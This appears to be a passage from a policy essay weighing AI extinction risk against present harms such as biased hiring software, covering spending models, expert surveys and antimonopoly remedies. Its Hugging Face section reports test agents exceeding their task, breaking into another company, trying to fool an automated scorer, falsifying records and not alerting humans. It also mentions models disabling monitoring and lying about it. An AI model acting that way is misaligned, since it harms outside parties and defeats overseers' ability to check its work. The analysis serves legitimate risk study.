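| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges, including a risk anywhere from zero to 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, because in those runs the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

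The $10 million figure is the firmest part of this calculation, since agencies already use it to decide which safety rules are worth their cost. The 1 per cent risk is a judgment, though it is lower than the median answers of 5 or 10 per cent that AI researchers gave in a survey Jones cites. The effectiveness of spending is a guess, because nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research changes the chance of extinction. The calculation still shows that someone who cares nothing for future generations could have good reason to spend heavily on preventing catastrophe, if the risk is near 1 per cent and money can reduce it.

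### Three ways it could happen

Jones uses one number to represent every kind of AI catastrophe. Apart from the slow erosion of democracy that Loi and colleagues describe, people who put catastrophe first mainly fear three things.

One catastrophic risk is that somebody uses AI to commit mass murder, most plausibly with a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which an OpenAI model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. The evidence of real danger is mixed. One recent study found that AI without safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone on harmless stand-in tasks, while earlier studies found little or no effect. An attacker would still need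 materials, equipment and practical skill.

Another possible catastrophe is loss of control. Bengio and colleagues explain that for this to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a position that gave it the opportunity. The tendency could arise by accident. Researchers once trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot, because it had learned a different goal from the one they intended. In other experiments, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. But Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a real loss of control.

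The third fear is that a few people seize power with AI that obeys them. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak. 80,000 Hours argues that a small group with a large AI workforce could do without such help. A general might control an automated army, or a company might build secret loyalties into systems that it sells to the government. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would also have less reason to keep its citizens healthy and content. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some forces work against this risk, such as competition that gives everyone access to good models. It also advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly, because nobody yet knows what works and a badly executed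 plan could backfire.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Critics object that all this is speculation. Past data cannot settle the matter, and the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that any trend in deaths from AI would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people fear. But researchers can observe parts of loss of control, and some of them appeared outside the laboratory in July 2026.

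To test how well AI agents could hack, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of them exercises in which each had to break into a practice program by a specified route and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI did not know this was happening at the time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

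OpenAI later let three people spend six days examining records of the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote as they worked. Two were staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack.

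The trouble usually began with exercises that could not be solved. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the practice programs were impossible to break by the specified route, and agents given these exercises looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they could produce the hidden data for any exercise. But they expected an automated scorer to read their records and fail any agent that had cheated, and most joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

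Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task. One concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one other called the activity malicious and stayed out. In roughly 1,300 records, the investigators found between three and six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, and none did. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. About 7 per cent of the records contained entries falsified by agents. These were small tests, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scorer and only rarely about deceiving people.

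The incident makes loss of control less speculative in two respects. First, Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that agents fail at longer tasks and lose track of their progress, but in July agents kept joint projects going for days and passed their notes to successors before their runs ended. Second, the agents used these abilities for a purpose nobody had given them, often after writing that nobody had authorised it.

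The Hugging Face incident is much weaker evidence that AI would try to take power. The agents were trying to pass a test, and when Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, some of those still running noted that their access had failed, then waited. The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI states in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models were running with reduced safeguards. The hacking test was also full of impossible exercises, which gave the agents a strong reason to cheat.

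The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could redact the report. The investigators could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things or how training had produced the behaviour. There was so much material that they relied on another AI model to read it, and they could not rule out that this model, which had taken part in the attack, had misled them. They also did not examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, though there is some evidence that it did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

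In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes that compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company, and that more capable models could then join and protect it. She fears that there may be no other warning as clear, because future agents may hide their tracks better.

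In *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering that could have prevented the break-in. She thinks people who talk about machines going rogue overlook that failure. She adds that attributing intent to the models helps OpenAI by excusing the company and making its products look powerful. A writer for Lawfare likewise argues that OpenAI turned the breach into a product demonstration, but doesn't suggest that the company staged the attack.

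Khlaaf may well be right that better engineering would have stopped the agents, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to rely on monitoring and restricted access. But this is little comfort to anyone who fears loss of control, because one of the world's leading AI companies did not take those precautions while testing its agents' ability to hack. Poor engineering explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them went on to attack another company. Future agents may also be harder to contain.

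### Unreliable probabilities

The regulator still can't tell from any of this how likely a catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments must set priorities and that the available probabilities are too unreliable to help. They would keep forecasts of distant, unique or rare events out of policy unless the system is purely physical, like an asteroid in orbit. This would exclude forecasts about the future of AI.

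Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that stating beliefs as probabilities makes forecasters accountable, because others can track who is usually right. This can work for the steps that might lead to extinction, though not for extinction itself, since nobody would be left to check. Cotra's forecast about hidden operations, for instance, can be checked at about the end of February 2027. A good record on such questions would be a reason to listen to a forecaster, but weak evidence that they can judge the chance of extinction.

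In Jones's model, risks of 1 per cent and 2 per cent both justify very large spending, so the regulator does not have to choose between them. But at 0.1 per cent the best amount to spend is nothing, and no existing evidence can establish whether the risk is closer to that or to 1 per cent. Uncertainty alone is still no reason to spend nothing, because only the average risk matters in the model. If she thought the risk was equally likely to be zero or 2 per cent, she should, according to the model, spend as though it were 1 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that she has no sound basis for those odds either.

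### Tiny chances of enormous losses

A related worry is that the argument would let anyone claim a government's budget by describing a terrible enough disaster, however unlikely.

This objection has little force against the version that counts only living people, because the possible loss is limited. In Jones's baseline, a 0.1 per cent risk justifies no spending. The objection is much stronger against the version that counts future generations. A trillion future people would be about 125 times the present population, and Jones values each future life at twice the remaining life of an average American today. Counting them all would increase the estimated loss about 250-fold, making spending worthwhile at a risk of roughly one in 100,000. Counting more future people would lower that threshold further. Someone who accepts this reasoning needs another principle for deciding when a chance is too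 small to act on.

### People harmed today

The remaining objection is that attention to extinction neglects people whom AI already harms. People who put catastrophe first can reply that an engineered pandemic would also kill the job applicants rejected by biased software. Preventing such a pandemic protects these applicants too, and on Jones's figures that protection is worth a great deal to each of them.

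That reply is sound but limited. Jones's model has a single representative person, so it cannot show who bears a harm or whether help should go first to the worst off.

Jones also compares spending on safety with private consumption, not with other public programmes. If he is right, society should buy fewer goods and more protection from catastrophe. That doesn't mean the regulator should take money from the hiring investigation, because the investigation may also be worth more than the consumption it displaces. Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips that AI runs on and spend the revenue on safety research. This tax would pay for the tests without cutting the budget for present harms.

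## The case that the two concerns support each other

A tax on chips could pay for both halves of the regulator's work, but her two groups of staff would still work separately. Since 2019, several writers have argued that such groups could help each other without anyone first changing the market. Their proposals differ mainly in how much the two sides would have to agree on.

### Cooperating without the same priorities

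Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued early on, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), a two-page comment in Nature Machine Intelligence, that the split into two camps was a mistake and that researchers should pay more attention to the connections between them. Opaque models are one connection, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields study them. A rejected applicant needs to see how a model reaches its output to learn why it marked her down, and a safety researcher needs the same to learn whether a model has hidden capabilities.

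Shared research of this kind only makes sense if lessons from today's systems carry over to later ones. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) lists whether they do among the questions that may divide the two communities. Some researchers treat the failures of present systems as early, small-scale versions of what could go wrong with advanced ones, while others think nobody can extrapolate that far. The break-in at Hugging Face supports the first view, because the agents were cheating on a test, which researchers had already seen on a smaller scale.

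Stix and Maas's own proposal requires less agreement. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle what to do without settling why. Such agreements suit long-running disputes that involve an urgent practical problem, and Stix and Maas credit them with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. For AI they suggest four areas: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military uses of AI, protecting public debate from disinformation, and limits on tools that let authorities steer what people see and think. Two officials might vote for the same limits on these tools, one because companies already manipulate their customers and the other because a future government could use the tools to make its own values permanent.

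Stix and Maas support the idea with historical cases. In the 1950s and 1960s a group of scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to a few concrete aims, won over officials in Washington and helped prepare the treaty that limited those systems in 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in 2003 and may have lost a chance to shape policy. But a few chosen cases cannot show how often a united front succeeds. The scientists who opposed missile defence also agreed on how nuclear deterrence worked, whereas the two AI communities disagree about the danger itself.

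Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement that leaves out the reasons for it may collapse without warning when circumstances change, and may cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. It may also be too vague to commit anyone to anything. Almost anyone can endorse "responsible AI development", but a certification scheme with named safety tests commits its supporters to something specific. The pause letter's signatories and their critics at DAIR shared some demands, which was a promising start, but neither side had to say which tests a company must pass.

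Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, propose that the two sides argue within a risk-management framework that companies already use. Risk managers place each risk on a grid by its likelihood and impact. Sætra and Danaher tentatively put human extinction from runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact. They put bias and discrimination at extremely high likelihood and a lower impact. A manager can then tolerate each risk, treat it by making changes, transfer it to someone else, or terminate the activity that causes it.

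For bias in hiring software, the natural choice is treatment, because a vendor can test its product and correct it. The choice is harder for extinction. Someone who thinks it very unlikely might acknowledge the risk and tolerate it for now, while the pause letter's signatories wanted to terminate the training of larger models, at least for a time. Sætra and Danaher add that the response should be proportionate to the risk, and that managers should consider all their risks together. Competent executives at a chemical company, for example, plan both to prevent a spill this year and to prepare for when the company can no longer emit so much carbon.

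People who use a grid like this have to say what they disagree about. A critic of the extinction warnings has to decide whether she thinks extinction is nearly impossible, or possible but less urgent than bias. But the grid can't be used to decide which risk deserves more money, because "low" might mean one in 100 or one in a million. Both sides also have to accept that they can judge a risk separately from the politics around it, and Sætra and Danaher expect some critics to refuse. Emily Bender has called people who warn of extinction "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms, and Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres link longtermism to an ideology grounded in eugenics. Someone who holds that view is unlikely to fill in a grid with the other side.

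The argument Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) make in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* requires the two sides to agree that governments should oversee AI at every major stage, from design and training to deployment and later adjustment, even if they disagree about how likely each risk is. Part of the argument is political. Fear of catastrophe brings attention and money to regulation from people who might not care much about privacy or discrimination. Laws against present harms give legislators something to amend when a new danger appears, which is easier than writing a new law.

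Their best example is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The same tests that can show whether a model produces toxic text also help reveal how it behaves in unfamiliar situations, how easily someone can manipulate it and how much dangerous information it contains.

The two concerns overlap only partly. Testers who look for slurs will not learn whether an agent would break into another company's servers, because testing for that takes different exercises and skills. But both kinds of test depend on the same legal power to demand access to a model before its release, and the regulator would have to win that power only once.

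Tokson and colleagues are less convincing when they say there is little reason to expect work on one kind of risk to interfere with work on the other. They count it as an advantage that laws against immediate harms might discourage open-source development, which is hard to regulate. Narayanan and Kapoor, who worry about concentrated power, would see that as a drawback, so people who agree on the need for systemic regulation can still want opposite rules.

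### How smaller harms could add up to a catastrophe

The harms may also be connected. If present harms make a catastrophe more likely, reducing them helps prevent one, and the regulator's staff would be working on the same problem even if they didn't get along.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could not recover. On the "decisive" route, one sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes the catastrophe. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller harms interact over years, each leaving society less able to absorb the next, until society collapses after an event it could once have survived. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

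A thought experiment set in 2040 illustrates the second route. Criminals first break into household devices to steal identities, then link the devices into networks that can attack power grids. Meanwhile, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible, constant surveillance has eroded trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. People can survive a long blackout if they believe official instructions and have savings to fall back on, but it would be much more dangerous in a society like this one.

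Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) warn in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* that replacing human labour could also weaken society by reducing the control people have through their votes and purchases.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make a related argument about systems that already existed when they wrote. An existential risk factor, a term they take from Toby Ord, is something that may not threaten humanity's future by itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond. War between great powers is the usual example. One of their chains leads to such a war:

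1. People in one country come to believe that a rival is overtaking it in AI. A US government commission, for instance, warned that America's technological predominance was under threat.
2. The belief feeds a sense on both sides that they are in an arms race.
3. The two governments cooperate less, take fewer safety precautions and invest in weapons such as drones that choose their own targets.
4. The chance of armed conflict between them rises, and they go to war.
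5. The war pushes them to use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to develop worse ones, and humanity does not recover.

The chain could break at several points. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their arms race in the missile treaty of 1972, so the second step need not lead to the third. They then competed for almost two more decades without fighting each other directly, so the third need not lead to the fourth. Humanity also recovered from both world wars.

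If each of the four links had an even chance of holding, the first step would lead to the last about 6 per cent of the time, which would be alarming. If each link had a one in ten chance, the figure would be one in 10,000, too low to justify any spending under Jones's model. Nobody has measured any of these chances. There are also many such chains, and some may reinforce one another, so a low figure for one chain does not mean the total is low.

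Most present harms do not fit into the chain. Correcting biased hiring software would not ease tension between two nuclear powers, and Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social risk has existential implications. The argument gives the regulator a reason to prioritise some present harms, including disinformation, insecure devices and mass surveillance, over others. The main reason for the hiring investigation is still how it would help job applicants.

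The accumulative hypothesis is also hard to test. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so nobody can tell whether a society that has recovered from ten shocks is robust or about to fail at the eleventh. The hypothesis is useful to the debate mainly because it doesn't depend on superintelligence, so people who think uncontrollable AI is a fantasy can still take catastrophic risk seriously. It offers little comfort to those who fear a sudden takeover, since a healthier democracy would not bring a misaligned system under control.

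### Whether the concerns compete for attention

If talk of extinction distracts from present harms, ordinary people who hear it should worry less about bias or job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans.

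Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts, one group about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read about existential threats.

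| Statement rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is capable of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI is capable of causing immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Immediate harms are likely (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing.*

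The headlines about extinction raised worry about extinction by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not reliably reduce worry about immediate harms. Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

One result does point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance. The third experiment did not reproduce this result. Its estimate was slightly positive, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, which makes a fall of 0.42 unlikely. Together, the experiments are good evidence against a large effect on individual readers, and better evidence than the preliminary studies that Häggström cited.

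These experiments cannot show what happens to budgets or to legislators' time. A participant can rate every risk highly, but a committee that spends a morning on extinction can't use that time to discuss hiring software. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether distraction affects funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can obscure documented harms.

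Institutional distraction would be hard to prove even with better data. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into steps and questions whether talk of extinction caused the effects that critics blame on it. ChatGPT's success, for example, may explain both the rush of investment and the growing fear of catastrophe. The paper accepts that some distraction could occur when people talk only about abstract future systems and openly play down current harms. Some speakers do this, but the signatories of the pause letter did not.

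### A ranking that mixes the two

If the two camps had separate fears, a large panel of experts might produce two separate lists. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 people who work on AI risk, from 37 countries, to assess 24 kinds of harm. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may revise their own. 214 people completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

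For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who was nearly sure of moderate damage but feared something worse could put 80 points on the middle level and 20 on the top one. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies take no additional measures against AI risks, and then that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Five risks ranked as the most severe under the first assumption.

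| Risk | What it covers | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI that can deceive, hack, design weapons or copy itself | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | Companies or states that race and release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People who use AI to attack others | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | A few groups that gain most of AI's power and benefits | 3.47 | 18.0% |
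| False information | AI that misleads people by accident | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The mix of risks in the top five matters more than their order, because the scores are almost identical. Accidental misinformation, a standard concern of AI ethics, appears alongside weapons and dangerous capabilities. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm. Under the second assumption, only five remained above 10 per cent, and these were just as mixed: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

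Part of this mixture comes from the definition of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted an event as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or an intangible harm on the scale of a worldwide collapse of democracy. A hundred billion dollars is about a third of one per cent of annual US output. Unemployment could easily cost that much without bringing humanity close to extinction, so a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from job losses and a 10 per cent chance from AI-designed weapons may refer to very different events.

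The panel's probabilities may also be too high. Its members were specialists in AI risk, not practised forecasters, and some had volunteered. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than the best forecasters do. For most questions, panel members also rated only the risks they knew, so as few as 34 people judged some risks.

Asking experts which risks worry them most is simpler and avoids the problem of definition. Every expert saw all 24 risks and chose up to three. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation with 23.5 per cent and deliberate disinformation and surveillance with 22.1 per cent. Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth with the loss of a shared sense of reality, at 21.6 per cent. If each expert had picked three at random, every risk would have received 12.5 per cent, so even the leading choice received only about twice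 the share expected by chance. The field has no agreed first priority. But a panel split evenly between the two camps would also produce a mixed list, even if no member shared both sets of fears, and the published averages don't show how many experts did.

The experts agreed more about who should act. For nearly every risk, they said that high or primary responsibility lay with the developers of general-purpose AI and with the governments and bodies that set rules for them. The people most exposed were users and the public. The agreement about responsibility supports a common programme more directly than the ranking does, because both groups of the regulator's staff would make demands of the same few companies. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which demands would work, but they do suggest that some risks persist because of how the market is structured, which engineers at a single company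 cannot change.

### Building up the government first

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) offer a common programme that starts with government instead of the market. They assume that AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years; that nobody knows what form this would take; that some government oversight will be unavoidable; and that governments need years to become competent at it. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate well.

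In practice, companies would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive findings confidentially to a government agency, and independent audits would come later. The law would protect employees who report dangers. Governments would test models themselves, help companies protect their systems from theft, and hire more technical experts than they currently need. Winter and Bullock consider the burden on companies negligible. They estimate that one reporting rule, which the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months.

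They prefer flexible rules because rigid ones go out of date quickly. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. An agency could have updated the definition, but California's legislature would have had to pass another bill.

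The programme could serve both groups of the regulator's staff. An engineer who can inspect a frontier model can probably inspect hiring software too, and a protected whistleblower can report either a security failure or a discriminatory product. Winter and Bullock also oppose sweeping federal bans on state AI laws, such as the ten-year moratorium that the US Senate rejected 99 to 1 in 2025. Without such a ban, states could act on present harms in the meantime.

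As a compromise, though, the essay favours people concerned with long-term risk. It hardly mentions discrimination and job losses, and its first assumption is the one that many people in AI ethics reject. Preparing to regulate later makes sense for future dangers, but it offers much less to someone like Derek Mobley, who says that software has already kept him from getting work.

The two sides would probably also disagree about when the preparation should end. Winter and Bullock want stronger rules once it is clear they are needed. Three months after Winter and Bullock's essay, Ajeya Cotra and Heidy Khlaaf drew very different lessons from the break-in at Hugging Face. Even a government with excellent information would have to choose between such interpretations.

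Winter and Bullock admit that a government that gains the power to regulate AI might abuse that power. They therefore leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals and suggest that officials be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

Winter and Bullock don't expect government expertise alone to make companies careful. They write that companies in a competitive market respond to the incentives they face, and that without liability for harm, an AI company would be unlikely to take as many precautions as society needs. Their programme would put off most regulation, but they want legislatures to start reforming liability law as soon as possible so that AI companies have to pay for harm they cause.

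## The case for market structure as the link

Liability law would change one of the incentives AI companies face, but the regulator's adviser makes the bridging claim about the market as a whole. Nobody has defended that claim in full, so the version below is a reconstruction from points that several writers make separately.

1. Features of the AI market cause many present harms.
2. The same features raise catastrophic risk.
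3. One change to the market would lower both.
4. Governments have tools that can make that change.
5. The change would last until the most dangerous systems arrive.

If all five premises are true, both groups of the regulator's staff have reason to support the change without accepting each other's priorities. The argument fails if any premise is false. For instance, if the effects faded before the most dangerous systems arrived, the change might still help today's job applicants, but people who fear catastrophe would have little reason to support it.

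In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professors Narechania and Sitaraman make a careful case for premise 1 and much of premise 4. 80,000 Hours provides most of the support for premise 2 and some for premise 3, since it thinks many measures against concentrated power would also make an AI takeover less likely. *We are fighting a shared battle* (2023), which Gideon Futerman posted under the name Deogin, comes closest to asserting the first three premises together. No one really defends premise 5. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the industry's structure is stable enough to regulate now, but that doesn't show that a different structure would last.

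Some of these writers blame market concentration, in which too few companies hold too much power, and others blame race dynamics. The AI industry can have both problems at once, because a few large companies can race each other, but fixing one problem may make the other worse.

### Four layers with few suppliers

Narechania and Sitaraman divide the AI industry into four layers, each of which depends on the ones below it. When someone asks ChatGPT for a joke, the application passes the request to one of OpenAI's models. The model runs in Microsoft's data centres, on chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures.

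| Layer | Leading companies | What keeps newcomers out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia designs 80 to 95 per cent of the graphics chips used for AI. TSMC had 58.5 per cent of contract chipmaking in 2022. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the smallest chips. | One of ASML's machines costs up to $200 million. |
| Cloud computing | Amazon has more than 30 per cent of the market and Microsoft nearly 20 per cent, with Google further behind. | Data centres cost a fortune to build, and customers who leave may have to pay fees and rewrite their software. |
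| Models | A few well-funded developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. | Training takes a great deal of data and computing power, and a model that already has users can learn from their queries. |
| Applications | Many companies, with new ones appearing constantly. | Very little at first, though serving millions of users is expensive. |

The figures date from 2021 to 2024, and more companies now compete to build models than Narechania and Sitaraman expected. They thought that only one or a few models might survive for each kind of task, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have all released strong general-purpose models. DeepSeek's cheap training run also suggests that entering the market is easier than it seemed. Narechania and Sitaraman also doubted that free, open models would end the largest companies' dominance, and that view has held up better. Anyone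 can download an open model, but running it for millions of people still takes chips and data centres that few companies own.

A company that owns several layers can use its position in one to gain an advantage in another. Google designs its own chips, runs its own data centres, trains its own models and sells applications built on them. Narechania and Sitaraman worry that such a company could charge rival developers more than it charges its own staff, or give its own staff the better model first. Several firms have complained that Amazon's cloud business copied products they ran on its servers. Investors may then avoid any start-up whose idea a large company could copy, and some economists call the markets they avoid a "kill zone".

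Other harms reach people who have never bought any AI. Concentration makes a few shareholders and executives very rich, and they can spend some of that wealth on lobbying. If most people get their information through a handful of models, the owners of those models have great influence over public debate. A single failure can also spread widely. Narechania and Sitaraman imagine a pandemic in which only one company can offer AI diagnosis and its model makes plausible mistakes, which doctors everywhere repeat. Both are law professors who mostly write about competition, but this worry is close to those of people who study catastrophe.

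### What an antimonopoly programme would do

Narechania and Sitaraman take most of their remedies from the law on railways, telephone networks and other utilities.

The strictest option is structural separation, which bars a company from certain lines of business. Under the Hepburn Act of 1906, American railways could not carry most goods from companies in which they had a stake, so they had no reason to favour their own freight. A similar rule for AI could stop cloud companies from also selling models and applications. Google, for example, would have to separate its data centres from its models. Such a rule would be fairly easy to enforce, because regulators would check only whether a company owns a forbidden business.

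Non-discrimination rules are milder. They let a company keep both businesses but require it to serve rivals on the same terms as itself, usually at published prices. They are less disruptive but harder to police, since officials have to look for subtle favouritism and customers may be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on. Interoperability rules would make it easier to leave a supplier. Developers could move their software from one cloud to another, much as people can already keep their number when they change phone companies.

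Governments could also provide some of the infrastructure themselves. A public cloud would give researchers and small companies an alternative, which would limit how much private providers could charge. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that this would backfire if governments rented the computers for it from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They also suggest cooperatives, such as a research cloud that universities, nonprofits and the government own together.

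They would rather set rules in advance than rely on antitrust lawsuits. A lawsuit can take years and deals with one company's conduct at a time, and American courts have made several kinds of case hard to win. For instance, a firm that accuses a rival of selling below cost to drive it out has to show that the rival could probably recover its losses later. During the delay, the industry may also grow politically strong enough to block any regulation.

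### Which present harms come from concentration?

These remedies would clearly help a start-up that rents computing power from a competitor, but it is less clear what they would do for a job applicant rejected by biased software. Narechania and Sitaraman give two reasons to think that market structure also affects bias and privacy.

The first argument is that competition forces companies to improve their products. Suppose one company has the only good software for diagnosing cancer, because it owns the medical records needed to train a rival. It can raise its prices and spend less on accuracy, since hospitals have no good alternative. A police force might have to use biased face recognition for the same reason. If buyers had more choice, they might prefer products that were less biased or protected privacy better.

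This argument works best when the buyer suffers from the defect. A hospital, for example, wants correct diagnoses. Biased hiring software harms applicants, but the employer buys it and may never notice the good candidates it has lost. Vendors will compete on what employers notice, such as price and speed. More competition would reduce bias in hiring software only if employers cared about bias, perhaps because a court had made them pay for it.

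The other reason is that the structure of the industry shows officials where to intervene. If hundreds of applications use the same few models, an official who makes the developers of those models test for bias can improve all the applications at once. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest that holding cloud or model companies liable for misuse would push them to screen their customers. That may well be true, but it supports using concentration rather than ending it, because officials would have many more companies to inspect if 100 of them made models. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that the cost of complying with such duties could keep newcomers out.

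Some present harms have little to do with market concentration. Applications are the most crowded layer of the industry, and a small vendor can build a biased ranking tool from one employer's past hiring decisions without help from a large AI company. Luka, which the Italian data protection authority fined over Replika, is a small company that had real competitors. Someone can also use a free model to write fraudulent emails whether or not the market is concentrated.

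A defender of premise 1 can reply that small vendors often build on large models and inherit their faults. If only one or two models exist for a task and they are flawed, so is every product built on them. This could explain some of the bias in small vendors' tools, but not bias that comes from the vendors' own data. The reply also gets weaker as the number of models grows. Narechania and Sitaraman write that neither competition nor regulation of the market is sure to cure discrimination, and they recommend market measures as a complement to rules that address it directly. Their evidence supports the claim that concentration causes some present harms and makes others harder to fix, but it does not show that concentration is the main cause of the harms that AI ethics researchers study most.

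### Power as a common enemy

Futerman makes a broader case for the bridging claim by blaming the power of AI companies, whatever their market share. In an essay published in March 2023, shortly before the pause letter, Futerman considers what people should want in each of two possible worlds. In one, AI is a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together without understanding them, and companies use talk of AGI to excuse the damage that their crude systems do. In the other, superintelligence is close, and the same companies are risking everyone's lives. In both, a few executives make decisions for billions of people without their consent.

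Futerman concludes that the two communities have the same opponents and should want much the same things: slowing or stopping research towards AGI, less hype and more public scrutiny. The proposed methods include competition law, lawsuits over harmful outputs, limits on computing power, and protest. Futerman works on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and reports that much smaller coalitions have held it back for at least a decade. The comparison is encouraging but optimistic, because solar geoengineering was not making anyone billions.

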